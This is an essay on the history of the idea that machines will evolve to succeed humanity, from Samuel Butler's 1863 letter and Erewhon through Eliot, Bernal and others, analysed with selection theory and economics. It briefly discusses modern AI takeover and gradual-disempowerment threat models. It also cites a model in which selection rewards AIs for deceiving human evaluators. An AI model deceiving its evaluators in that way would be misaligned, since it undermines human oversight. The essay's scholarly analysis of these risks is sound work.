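# Machines as humanity's evolutionary successors: the idea from Samuel Butler to Hans Moravec and since

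## What it means for machines to evolve and compete

Machine succession is the idea that machines will take humans' dominant place on Earth by outcompeting or outlasting them, roughly as one species displaces another. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, proposed it in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. Butler wrote that people were "creating our own successors". Passages of the letter appear in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines that breed. In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec put the idea in economic terms by forecasting a robot economy. Hendrycks (2023) applied it to artificial intelligence in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI systems that spread at people's expense.

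Machines can succeed humanity without rebelling against it. Each step can be a purchase or an upgrade that some person had good reason to make, and no machine need want anything or break any rule. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), by contrast, artificial workers rise against their makers and exterminate them.

Writers on AI risk still divide along this line. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts the conventional accounts, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, with newer ones in which people gradually lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), one of the newer accounts, argues that people lose influence as companies save money by replacing them with AI, grow richer, and use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement. It concludes that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. If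 that is right, even a perfect safeguard against treacherous machines would not rule out succession.

### Natural selection and its three conditions

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* illustrates it with one of Darwin's examples. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They raise more cubs, which inherit the long legs, so long legs spread through the population over many generations.

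In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument for evolution by natural selection to three conditions, which he reworded in 1978: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Together these conditions are supposed to be enough for a population to evolve.

None of the three conditions requires genes, so in principle machines and products can meet them too. Hendrycks calls the second condition "retention" and requires only that each new version resemble the one before. His example is web browsers. Chrome's tabs and pop-up blocking drew users, Internet Explorer lost them, and Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into its rival's product. AI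 systems fit the pattern even more closely. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, test the variants, and keep the successful changes for later generations.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes populations that meet the conditions of variation, inheritance and reproduction and still do not change. For example, if each of two types spreads whenever it is the rarer one, the population settles at a stable mixture and neither type replaces the other.

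A second complication is that machine variants mostly come from engineers (and now from other AI systems) trying to make something better. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, argues that selection does not require random variation, and can act even on variants that tend towards success from the start. But selection then explains less of the result. A good browser, for example, owes much to its programmers as well as to the survival of the best browsers.

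### Fitness, and who decides it

Fitness here means the rate at which a variant spreads, whatever its merit. Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness, and the word has been easy to mistake for praise ever since. Hendrycks points out that a product that only appears useful can spread just as a useful one does.

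How fast things reproduce matters as well as how many offspring they leave. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, so every individual leaves two offspring. Type A splits every day and type B every second day. The two types are equally fit under Lewontin's later wording, which counts offspring, yet after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. This difference matters when comparing machines with people, because a software company can issue several new versions in the time a child takes to learn to read.

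People often decide which variants multiply, as when a pigeon breeder lets only the birds with the finest tails mate. Biologists call this artificial selection, and it can eliminate variants as ruthlessly as nature does. Darwin recorded that in Yorkshire long-horned cattle displaced the old black cattle, and short-horns then displaced the long-horns. Each breed disappeared because farmers chose to keep a different one, without the cattle having to fight each other.

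Machines have so far evolved under this kind of selection. In 1860, Darwin's American friend Asa Gray compared the history of boats to the history of species. Old boats wear out, builders choose the best sorts for each use and improve on them, and clumsy intermediate forms disappear. "If boats could engender", Gray wrote, the variations would pass down as they do in cattle. Since they cannot, boatbuilders copy them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own descendants, but humans still control selection, because an AI's fitness is the amount of computing resource that humans choose to give its descendants.

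Godfrey-Smith notes that the line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance for biology, since preference and choice play a part in plenty of natural cases. It matters a great deal for succession, because a breeder can choose docile animals or stop breeding. This is only partly reassuring. One of Harris's results is that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, selection will raise both the ability and the deception. A breeder may also not feel free to stop if all the neighbours raise a more profitable animal.

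### Losing share and dying out

Lewontin's conditions describe which variants become more common relative to others. They leave out the struggle for existence, the competition for scarce food or space that Darwin thought essential. So even if machines become a larger share of everything, it doesn't follow that people will vanish. That conclusion needs an extra premise, which some arithmetic can identify.

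If a population of 10,000 grows 3% a year and another of 990,000 grows 2% a year, the ratio of the first to the second rises by a factor of 1.03/1.02 each year, a little under 1%. Over 1,000 years that compounds to a factor of about 17,260, which turns a ratio of 1 to 99 into about 174 to 1. The first population's share of the total rises from 1% to about 99.4%.

The slower population has also grown in every one of those years and is now nearly 400 million times its original size, even though it has lost almost all of its share of the total.

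If the total is instead held at one million, both populations still grow each year as before, but some shortage then cuts them by the same proportion until a million remain. Their shares change exactly as they did without the limit, but the population whose share is shrinking now also falls in number.

| Year | Share of the faster population | Slower population, no limit | Slower population, total held at one million |
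|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| 500 | 57% | about 20 billion | about 430,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | about 390 trillion | about 5,700 |
| 1,500 | 99.996% | about 8 quintillion | about 44 |
| 2,000 | over 99.9999% | about 160 sextillion | none |

The growth rates are the same in both cases, and only the limit causes deaths. Harris's model therefore lists the abundance of each type separately from its share of the population. The assumption of unlimited growth shouldn't be pushed too far, since no planet could feed the 390 trillion in the third column if they were much larger than insects. Growing populations eventually reach some limit, and the outcome depends on whether they reach the same one.

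A succession could also happen without anyone dying from it, if humans lost their position to machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this loss of position as a separate outcome, in which people might remain numerous and materially prosperous while permanently losing any real influence over where civilisation goes.

The last column of the table rests on the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, which holds that two species that live on exactly the same limited resource cannot coexist indefinitely. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" and illustrated it with an imaginary bank. The bank has two depositors and pays one of them 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, it confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to what he holds.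 Eventually the second depositor has everything, but if the two began with equal deposits, it would take about 190,000 years for the first to be down to his last cent. Under a shared limit, even a tiny advantage decides who wins, but its size determines whether that happens soon enough to matter to anyone now alive.

*The Struggle for Existence* (1934), by the Russian biologist Gause, describes the classic laboratory case of competition. Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, in small tubes with a fixed daily ration of bacteria to eat. Each species did well alone. Together, both grew for about five days, until they were eating the whole ration. Gause also removed a tenth of the animals every day to count them. The faster-breeding species, *P. aurelia*, replaced its losses each time and took over some of the food that had supported *P. caudatum*, which dwindled away.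 During the first five days, an observer counting only *P. caudatum* would have seen no sign of this decline.

*Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a Macmillan textbook figure on the same experiments, shows *P. caudatum* surviving alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast. Gause observed that closely related species coexist in nature by occupying somewhat different niches, or ways of living.

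It is less clear how far the competitive exclusion principle applies outside the laboratory. Many species of plankton share the open sea while living on sunlight and the same few dissolved minerals, which seems to violate it. Hardin argued that no observation can refute the principle by itself, because an ecologist who sees two species coexist will look for the difference between them that allows it. This makes the principle a weak tool for prediction, as Hardin conceded when he described the flour beetles that Thomas Park kept in closed containers for more than a decade. One of the two species always died out, but under some conditions the experimenters could not tell in advance which. The principle therefore cannot show that machines will exclude people, but it is useful for deciding what to examine, namely what both need and whether either can live on something else.

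### Firms, wages and staying alive

Firms compete for customers. Hardin cites the French mathematician J. Bertrand, who in 1883 considered two merchants with identical goods. Whichever of them cuts the price takes all the trade, so each keeps undercutting the other. The firm with lower costs can go on cutting after its rival has to stop. Profitable firms then grow and unprofitable ones shrink or close, a process known as market selection. Firms can escape this competition by selling something slightly different, as a species can by eating a different food, or by agreeing on prices in a cartel. Governments pass laws against monopoly to stop one firm from taking the whole market. When a firm closes, its workers and owners normally survive and find other work. They can live on that work only if it pays at least their subsistence income, the least on which a person can stay alive. Suppose food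 and shelter cost a worker at least ten dollars a day, and a machine can do the same day's work for four. No employer has a reason to offer more than four for that job, so the worker must live on something else, such as a different job, savings, rent, a pension or a gift.

Anyone who forecasts a succession therefore has to explain what does the selecting, what machines and people compete for, and what keeps people alive once machines do most things better. The selector may be a shortage of food or energy, or customers, or an engineer who could choose otherwise. Two populations that need different things can both grow for a very long time, but if both need the same scarce input, such as land or electricity, the faster-growing one may displace the other, as in Hardin's bank. Butler argued in 1863 that people would survive because the machines would need them for feeding and repair.

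## Samuel Butler's argument, 1863 to 1872

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) refused to enter the Church, and his father, a clergyman, strongly disapproved of his plan to be a painter, so he became a sheep farmer. He sailed for New Zealand in 1859, soon after leaving Cambridge. *Babbage Meets Darwin* places his sheep run about 90 miles south-west of Christchurch. In an 1865 letter reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he told Darwin that the *Origin* had "thoroughly fascinated" him, although he knew nothing of natural history.

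Butler, who knew livestock, used the animals of the province to explain Darwin's theory in a dialogue between two friends, which the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed anonymously in December 1862. Settlers had brought cats, and the cats had eaten most of the quail. One friend predicts that once the cats have eaten the larks too, famine will kill the weaker and slower cats, and the survivors will improve the breed just as careful culling improves a flock. A copy reached Darwin, who apparently sent it to a magazine editor in March 1863 and praised its clear and accurate account of his theory. By June 1863, Butler had applied the theory to machines.

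In 1860, Asa Gray compared boats with species, perhaps the first comparison in print between technology and evolving life. Gray wanted to make Darwin easier to follow, so he had no reason to ask how boats would develop in the future. Butler took Darwin's theory for granted and asked what it implied for the future of machines and the people who made them.

### The letter of 1863

On 13 June 1863 the *Press* printed Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler began by comparing how fast machines and living things had developed. He suggested that all machinery descends from the lever and had advanced as far as the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day, while animals and plants had developed slowly. He called machines a new kingdom of nature, which had arisen after the animals as the animals had arisen after the plants.

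Butler offered the tobacco pipe as evidence that machines descend from earlier forms. Early pipes had a broad, flat projection under the bowl so that they could rest on a table without marking it. By Butler's time this had shrunk to a useless bump, which he compared to rudimentary organs in animals, such as the remnants of hind legs inside a whale. He also thought that watches might one day make clocks as extinct as the great reptiles.

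Butler wrote that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. He added in a footnote that useless organs are rarer in machines than in animals because "human selection" acts more promptly than natural selection, although people sometimes choose badly and nature, in the long run, never does. The letter therefore describes artificial selection, in which the people who make and buy machines select them as farmers select livestock.

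This makes the conclusion harder to reach, since a farmer who breeds sheep for a century gets better sheep and is still in charge of them. Butler expected a different outcome with machines because, he wrote, engineers gave them more "self-regulating, self-acting power" every year, and this power would be to them what intellect had been to humanity. Machines that need less attention save their owners money. Unlike sheep farmers, the people who buy these machines are breeding for independence, whether or not they want it.

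Butler predicted that people would, in the course of ages, find themselves the inferior race, and would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He described the machines with something close to reverence. They would have no jealousy, avarice or guilty conscience, and people would look up to them as the height of what the best and wisest human could aim at.

He then argued that people might be quite comfortable under the machines. Farmers treat their animals kindly on the whole, he wrote, and people would probably live better as domestic animals than they do in their present wild state. Machines could not eat them, and would need human servants to feed and repair them, help produce their young, and bury dead machines or rework their remains into new ones. So the machines would treat people well out of self-interest.

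That bargain assumes that being needed brings good treatment and that the need will last. Butler claimed that eating meat had added far more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away, which is plausible only if a short life counts as a large benefit to a sheep that would otherwise never have lived. His comparison also leaves out that a farmer decides how many animals to keep and which of them may breed, and that a useful breed is safe only until the farmer finds a more useful one.

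The second assumption is that machines will go on needing people, and Butler contradicts himself on this in the letter. He first says that people will always make the new machines. A few sentences later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, because this is in people's interest and they would like nothing more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". If he was right the second time, the self-interest that keeps the bargain going would also end it, because people would gain from each improvement that made machines need them less.

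Butler ended his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine of every sort and a return to the primeval condition of humanity. If anyone answered that this was impossible, he wrote, the answer itself proved that human servitude had begun. This doesn't follow, as an earlier example in the letter shows. Butler had pointed out that if every animal in Britain except man died, and the country could get nothing from abroad, the loss of human life would be fearful. People and their livestock depend on each other, but people still make the decisions, so being unable to live without machines does not prove that people serve them.

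Some better evidence for Butler's claim that humans were becoming slaves to machines was the growing number of people who spent their lives tending them. But he also expected machines to treat humans kindly because they needed this tending. If machines stopped needing it, the supposed slavery would end, and humans would lose that protection.

### Machines as limbs

Butler returned to England in 1864 and took up painting. In July 1865 he published two more pieces on machines, which contradict each other. "The Mechanical Creation" appeared on 1 July in the *Reasoner*, a London journal. In the 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, Butler described it as the 1863 letter rewritten and enlarged. On 29 July the *Press* in Christchurch printed "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken piece of night-time study"). In it Butler referred to himself as a "previous correspondent" who had been mistaken to treat machines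 as animals and to expect their triumph over humanity.

According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler wrote the second piece first, although the publication dates make it look as if he changed his mind within a month. He had therefore already set out the case against mechanical successors when he enlarged the case for them. It seems more likely that he was trying out two descriptions of the same facts than that he had given one of them up.

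The piece opens with the claim that a late glass of hot whisky and water gives its author prophetic powers. Butler told a friend that he had written it on tea and had thought over nearly every sentence, and he doubted whether it should be published.

Butler held that chance and change, over millions of years, had shaped the limbs of animals without any forethought on the animals' part. Then an ape learned to carry a stick. It leaned on the stick until walking upright became a habit and then part of its build, beat its younger brothers with it, and eventually found that it would serve as a lever. From then on, the ape's descendants could add limbs to themselves on purpose. Butler called the result a "vertebrate machinate mammal". He counted an umbrella as one of its organs and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people could own at once, and he said it kept part of its memory in a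 pocket-book. He thought bees had an advanced civilisation but, lacking proper hands, had never thought of adding outside limbs to their own, so to human eyes they stay the same from century to century.

Selection still operates in this version, but it acts on people together with their tools. Butler wrote that natural selection had preserved the new limbs and incorporated them into human society. A better machine makes its owner fitter, and people who lack it lose out.

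From this Butler concluded that the important varieties of the human species were now the rich and the poor. A rich man could travel from New Zealand to England at will, while a poor man's legs kept him within narrow limits. Butler proposed to measure people by the horsepower they could afford to set in motion, and by that measure he judged the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world had ever seen. He also ranked whole peoples by their tools, and wrote about Aboriginal Australians and the Chinese with the contempt common in his day. He conceded that such a scale measured only physical organisation, not honesty or endurance. On this view, people without machines have reason to fear those who own them, though nobody has to fear the machines themselves.

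In both accounts, machines change in the same way and people do the choosing. The accounts differ on whether a machine carries out somebody's decision. A limb does what its owner wants, which is why the Rothschild in Butler's example has an army of limbs. In the 1863 letter, Butler looked ahead to machines that regulate themselves. Both descriptions could be right, at different times or of different machines, and a machine could gradually change from a limb into something else.

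### The Book of the Machines

In the autumn of 1870 a friend, Frederick Broome, suggested that Butler string his old articles together into a book. The result was *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel whose title is roughly "nowhere" spelt backwards. A traveller crosses a mountain range and finds a country whose people had destroyed all their advanced machinery some five hundred years before. He translates the treatise that persuaded them, "The Book of the Machines". Its fictional author repeats much of the 1863 letter, including the example of clocks and watches, and answers objections that Cellarius had not addressed.

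He starts by arguing that machines could become conscious. An observer of the early Earth, then a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have said that nothing conscious could ever come of it, and would have been wrong. The author then considers a flower that closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, as if it knew its own interest. If that counts as a degree of consciousness, he argues, then the higher machines may have the beginnings of it too. If it is mere mechanism, then people descended from things that had no consciousness at all, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way. This shows at most that conscious machines are possible, not that they are likely, and the author's main fear doesn't depend on them.

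He fears the speed at which machines are advancing. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, yet machines have made most of their progress in the last thousand, and the world might easily last another twenty million. He admits that the existing machines are harmless, but he wants to destroy the most advanced of them anyway, while people still can. Cellarius had imagined machines free of every evil passion, but the Erewhonian author doubts that it will ever be safe to put much trust in the moral sense of any machine.

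In a passage about railway engines, Butler distinguishes a machine that serves as a human limb from one that is a rival. One engine whistles in alarm and another gets out of its way, but only because a driver hears the whistle. Butler asks whether machines might one day be built to hear for themselves. The driver would then no longer link the signal to the response, and the argument that the engine is merely a long leg would lose most of its force.

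The obvious objection is that machines cannot reproduce. The author replies that other machines already make nearly all machines systematically, and he thinks a system for reproducing things deserves to be called a reproductive system. The critic says that people make the machines do this, but the author answers that red clover cannot set seed without the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of the clover's system, and people may be part of the machines' system in the same way.

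A critic might also object that a machine for making thimbles is not itself a thimble, so it does not reproduce after its own kind. Butler has the author reply that few creatures do so directly. A butterfly's egg becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before it becomes a butterfly. Most ants leave breeding to others, and some classes of machine might likewise breed for the rest. The author also argues that a complicated machine is "a city or society" whose members each come from their own line of parents, and that the higher machines will have a great many parents.

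This answers the objection well as it stands, because none of Lewontin's conditions requires a machine to produce its copies alone. If people and machines together make more of one engine than another, that engine spreads. But clover that needs bees to reproduce cannot outlast them, and a machine that needs human help to reproduce can come to dominate people's lives but cannot replace them altogether. By itself, then, the argument from the clover supports the bargain of 1863 rather than the extinction of humanity. To reach extinction, the author has to suppose that people will breed the need for themselves out of the machines.

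Butler's author supposes that self-interest will be enough to keep people improving machines. He says people turn to a machine wherever they need precision, because calculating machines never drop a figure and looms never drop a stitch. They spend incalculable time and thought on making machines breed better, and he sees no limit to what these improvements might add up to over many generations. The friend in the 1862 dialogue defended Darwin in a similar way, telling his opponent that he could not reject the theory unless he could show a limit to variation. The argument is weak in both places, because failing to name a limit doesn't show that there is none. Buyers also stop paying for improvements that are no longer worth the price. The author's case is stronger where he can name improvements that people will always pay for, and reducing the number of people needed to run a machine is probably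 one of them.

He also explains why a worried owner does not simply stop. Animals progress by struggling with each other, but machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them. A manufacturer who keeps good machines and scraps bad ones prospers, while one who does not falls behind his competitors and may be ruined. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes this as people and machines evolving together, driven by the market. People choose among machines, and competition then weeds out the people who chose badly. The 1863 letter covered only people's selection of machines, which is why Butler could ask every well-wisher of humanity on its last page to break machines without considering what would happen to the first person who tried it.

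The author also returns to the domestication bargain, but now attributes it to his opponents. They say that the change will be too gradual to offend anybody's pride, will never bring people and machines into open conflict, and will leave people better off than before so long as they are of some use to the machines. He does not really dispute that people would be comfortable, but he is horrified that his race should be surpassed at all, as horrified as he would be to learn that his remote ancestors were not human. Readers who accept Darwin already know this about their own ancestors and have learned to live with it, so the comparison is strange, and Butler probably meant them to notice.

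His remedy is milder than Cellarius's. He says people would die out within six weeks without any tools or clothing, so the Erewhonians must keep the simple machines. After years of wrangling, they destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. A civil war between the machinists and the anti-machinists is said to have killed half the population, and the anti-machinists won it by using every known improvement in weapons and inventing several new ones. Mountains cut Erewhon off from any country that might have kept its machines and overtaken it.

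Only one Erewhonian seriously tries to answer the treatise, and Butler gives him the argument of "Lucubratio Ebria", that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies. But this writer fears that machines might make people so equal in power, and competition so much gentler, that those with weak bodies would survive and pass on their weakness. The whole body might eventually become rudimentary, like the useless bump on the tobacco pipe, leaving a man nothing but "soul and mechanism". By the writer's own theory, though, an umbrella is as much a part of a person as an arm, and an organism that grows stronger limbs in one place and weaker ones in another has not obviously degenerated. The loss would matter if people ever had to manage without the machines, or if they lost control of them.

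*Babbage Meets Darwin* attributes this fear to Butler himself because the novel's characters develop ideas from his earlier essays. But those essays disagree with each other, and the Erewhonian who fears for the body is the one who denies that machines are rivals. It is safer to treat the two positions as sides of a debate that Butler presented first in the essays and again in the novel.

### Whether Butler was mocking Darwin

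Several reviewers took the chapters on machines for an attempt to reduce Darwin's theory to an absurdity. Butler wrote to Darwin about this on 11 May 1872, calling the idea that machines will supplant humanity an "obviously absurd theory". He said he had first developed it for fun, and had put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop who had argued that the Bible's account of divine government resembles the workings of nature, and that God was therefore the author of both. Samuel Butler had kept quiet about this partly because he thought the book already contained enough heresy.

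Butler gave the same account publicly in the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872. He wrote that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin, and that the chapters were an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He still declined to name the book he was aiming at. He told Darwin that the new edition had cleared him of "having intended no villainy by the machines", presumably meaning that it had made his innocence plain.

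Butler admired Darwin, who was famous, and had an obvious motive to reassure him, so his word alone does not settle the matter, but his earlier conduct supports it. In 1863 he had defended Darwin in the *Press*, under the initials "A. M.", against an anonymous critic whom he believed to be the Bishop of Wellington, and he admitted to Darwin that he had been "really exceedingly angry". Butler later took a very different attitude, as his editor R. A. Streatfeild notes, and in *Evolution, Old and New* he gave much of the credit to older evolutionists. His quarrel with Darwin came after *Erewhon*, so it is weak evidence of what he meant in 1863 or 1872.

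Butler respected Darwin but could still have been joking about mechanical successors, and his letter to Darwin is the plainest evidence that he was. His 1901 preface also supports this reading. In it, he traced *Life and Habit* (1877), which presents his theory of heredity as a form of memory, back to the piece that treated machines as limbs, and he called the later theory quite sound. Later scholars have disagreed about his intentions, according to Lee Holt's study of Butler. The novelist E. M. Forster, who learned from Butler's technique, called him "a master of the oblique" and praised the way he muddled the actual with the impossible until a reader could not tell them apart. The historian Lewis Mumford thought that only the closing call to destroy all machines should be taken with a grain of salt, according to the blog post *darwin among the machines*.

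Butler's own explanation identifies a real weakness in the argument. The pipe, the watch and the clover show that machines resemble living things in how they descend and multiply, but not that machines will resemble them in other ways, such as having interests of their own or coming to rule. Much of the treatise wrongly infers the second kind of likeness from the first. The claim about competition does not rest on any likeness. If owners who refuse better machines lose to owners who buy them, and better machines need fewer people, then people may become less necessary. Butler may have written that part for fun as well, but readers can check it against what firms and workers do. In 1951 Alan Turing cited Butler when he discussed machines that might outstrip people, and in 1997 George Dyson reused the title of the 1863 letter for a book.

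## Economists, novelists and scientists after Butler, 1867 to 1932

In about 1867 Alfred Marshall (1842–1924), a young fellow of St John's College, Cambridge, imagined machines that could evolve without people choosing and copying them, as Butler's machines required. Marshall later helped to found modern economics and hoped to model it on biology, but in the 1860s he was more interested in philosophy, especially in how much of the mind a mechanism could explain. He read four papers on such questions to the Grote Club, a Cambridge discussion society, beginning in March 1867. The third, "Ye Machine", was not published until 1994, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, so it almost certainly did not influence the novelists and scientists who took up the subject after him.

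### Selection without a breeder

Marshall's machine can sense its surroundings and act on them, and its brain is a large collection of wheels of various sizes. Whenever two wheels turn at the same time, the machine joins them with a light, loose band. The next time one of them turns, the band pulls the other round too, or slips if something holds that wheel back. Every repetition tightens the band. If one wheel turns when the machine sees a flame and another when it feels heat, then after enough flames the band will be so tight that the sight of a flame alone turns the heat wheel, and the machine has learned to connect the two. Psychologists now call this associative learning. Marshall also described how the machine could learn from the good or bad results of its actions. He then added a second set of works, the "Cerebrum", to let it think through a chain of future events.

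Marshall suggested that the machine might also make others like itself, as the theologian William Paley had imagined a watch doing. Accidents would make these descendants differ slightly from their parent. The ones best suited to their environment would get fuel most easily, and so would have "the greatest chance of prolonged activity". Marshall pointed out that natural selection needs only mechanical causes, so it would operate fully among such machines.

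This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, a century before Lewontin stated them, and selection comes from the need for fuel rather than from human buyers, as it did in Butler. But a machine that ran for a thousand years without making another would have no effect on later generations, so lasting longer counts as fitness only if the machines that last longer also make more copies. That seems likely enough if they copy themselves at a steady rate.

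Marshall thought selection might help machines to cooperate, exchange ideas and develop sympathy and a moral character. He also thought a very powerful machine might discover laws of nature unknown to people and dig its own coal where nobody knew there was any. He was writing about the mind, not the future of humanity. But such a machine would not need the human servants on whom Butler's bargain of 1863 depended, and it would use the same coal supply as people.

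In 1929 the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, described a competition for energy on a much larger scale. He proposed hollow globes about ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people in orbit round the sun. The inhabitants would live on sunlight absorbed by the outer shell and recycle all their waste. A globe could reproduce by building another against its outer wall and releasing the new one once it could support itself. As the globes multiplied, they would develop differently and compete for sunlight and for the asteroids and meteors they needed to grow. Bernal thought this pressure might eventually drive some colony to leave for another star.

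Bernal reckoned that the Earth receives only one two-billionth of the sun's energy. At that ratio, a civilisation that began by using all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, and increased its use by 1% a year, would need the sun's entire output after about 2,150 years. People live inside Bernal's globes, so the competition is between groups of people, each with its own machinery, much like the rich and the poor in Butler's "Lucubratio Ebria".

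### Why people dwindle

George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) includes a short chapter, "Shadows of the Coming Race", in which the narrator, Theophrastus, argues about machinery with his friend Trost. Trost believes machines will soon do all the unpleasant work and free people for higher things. Theophrastus has seen a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold sovereigns one by one and sort the good from the bad. He worries machines will take all the humble jobs while some people are still unfit for the highest ones.

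Trost answers that machines are only extensions of the human body, as Butler had argued in 1865, and would stop without people to build and feed them. Theophrastus replies that Trost himself expects better machines to need less tending. If that continues, he says, machines may one day feed and repair themselves and reproduce, and natural selection will then drive people out altogether.

By then few people will be left to drive out. Almost everyone will have become pale and flabby from having nothing to do, and will have few and sickly children. The inventors and calculators will last longer, until the strain of following the machines' work wears out their nerves. Eliot does not explain what people live on in the meantime, but hunger doesn't seem to be the problem. Theophrastus compares people to the characters in fables who command demons, have to keep them busy, and find that too much gets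 done too quickly.

The biology behind Eliot's prediction is weak. Muscles waste when people don't use them, but parents do not pass that weakness on to their children. A population in which most families are small may also survive, because the families that still have many children make up more of each generation. If their children tend to have large families too, whether by inheritance or upbringing, numbers should eventually recover. For Eliot's prediction to come true, idleness would have to lower birth rates faster than the growing share of large families could raise them.

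Butler thought that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, though his friend Eliza Savage may have suggested this to him in a letter of September 1879. *Babbage Meets Darwin* argues that Eliot could easily have had the idea without him. She read the *Origin* within days of its publication, was a close friend of Herbert Spencer and later knew the Darwins, and her partner, George Henry Lewes, wrote about whether animals are machines. But her title refers to *The Coming Race* (1871), a novel by her friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton. When *Erewhon* came out anonymously in 1872, many readers took it for the sequel, and sales fell by 90% when they learned that Butler had written it. So she may well have been alluding to Butler, and an allusion that she expected readers to catch would not be theft. Theophrastus says that the ideas "seem to be flying about in the air with other germs".

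Fifty years later, two magazine writers described the human population collapsing long before humanity's end. The British author S. Fowler Wright published "Automata" in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in September 1929. Glenn (2010), in *Radium-Age Robots*, summarises its three episodes. In the first, a distinguished scientist tells the British Association for the Advancement of Science that machines will soon take over humanity's privileges. In the second, some time after the twentieth century, intelligent machines are everywhere and people have almost stopped having children. In the third, one of the last humans is drawing a picture, a task machines cannot do because it takes imagination. He doesn't finish it properly, which is punishable by death.

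Wright fiercely opposed birth control, as Glenn notes, so the shortage of children probably owes as much to that as to his opinion of machines. The artist's position follows more directly from Butler's bargain, because he stays alive only as long as he can do one thing the machines can't, and when he does it badly he has nothing else to offer. By then the machines can design their own offspring and no longer need people to service them, according to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of early twentieth-century writing on the subject. In Wright's story, only a war disastrous enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented this.

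Campbell (1932), in *The Last Evolution*, imagined kinder machines. In the year 2538 they do all the necessary work, and people live on what they produce. Most people spend their time on games, sports and mock battles. The population has nevertheless fallen from nearly ten billion in 2100 to two million in 2500, for reasons Campbell does not give. Invaders from another star then sweep the Earth with a ray that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed, and the machines fight to save their makers but fail.

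The invasion means that nobody on Earth is to blame for the extinction, but by then 99.98% of the population has already gone, over four centuries of peace and plenty. That is a fall of about 2.1% a year, which corresponds to a little over one child per woman if a generation lasts 28 years. Several countries have birth rates about that low today, so Campbell's figures are less absurd than they look. But the rate would have to stay that low for fourteen generations, without people from larger families becoming a growing share of the population.

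Campbell's people depend on the machines' continued willingness to provide for them. He returned to the idea in "The Machine" (1935), written under the name Don A. Stuart. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a machine in the story meets all the basic needs of a humanlike race, who gradually lose the ability to look after themselves and treat it as a god, so it leaves the planet for their own good.

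### Mechanical man

Bernal expected some people to become machines. He reckoned that a civilised worker's limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in his food, and that a person who lives mainly by thinking would be better off without them. After 60 to 120 years of ordinary life, surgeons would move the brain into a short, rigid cylinder, supply it with blood artificially and connect its nerves to instruments and machinery. The brain might then live for three hundred years, or perhaps a thousand. Several brains could join into a compound mind that would outlive its original members, and synthetic parts could gradually replace the brain cells.

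Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and thought that mechanical man was truer to the tradition of evolution. He considered natural selection too slow, though, and proposed to copy its methods and take short cuts. He expected people to use artificial life as a servant and to let it evolve freely only in experiments.

It isn't obvious what advantage mechanical man would have over everyone else, since an ordinary person with good enough controls could run the same machinery from a chair. Bernal considered this objection and conceded that the first transformed people might perform worse than healthy ones, though they would still be better off than dead. He replied that the body must eventually limit human development, but this assumes that controls can only get so good, and he offered little evidence for it. He had a better argument for space, where he thought a person without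 most of a body, and without its large intake of oxygen, would be much better placed.

Bernal supposed that only scientists, technicians and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would change, and that they would separate from the rest. The majority would enjoy the food and comfort that the scientists' system produced and be content to let others run it. If they ever noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to act. Scientists' loyalty to the rest of humanity and their dependence on it for recruits and technical help stood in the way of this split, but Bernal expected both obstacles to weaken with time.

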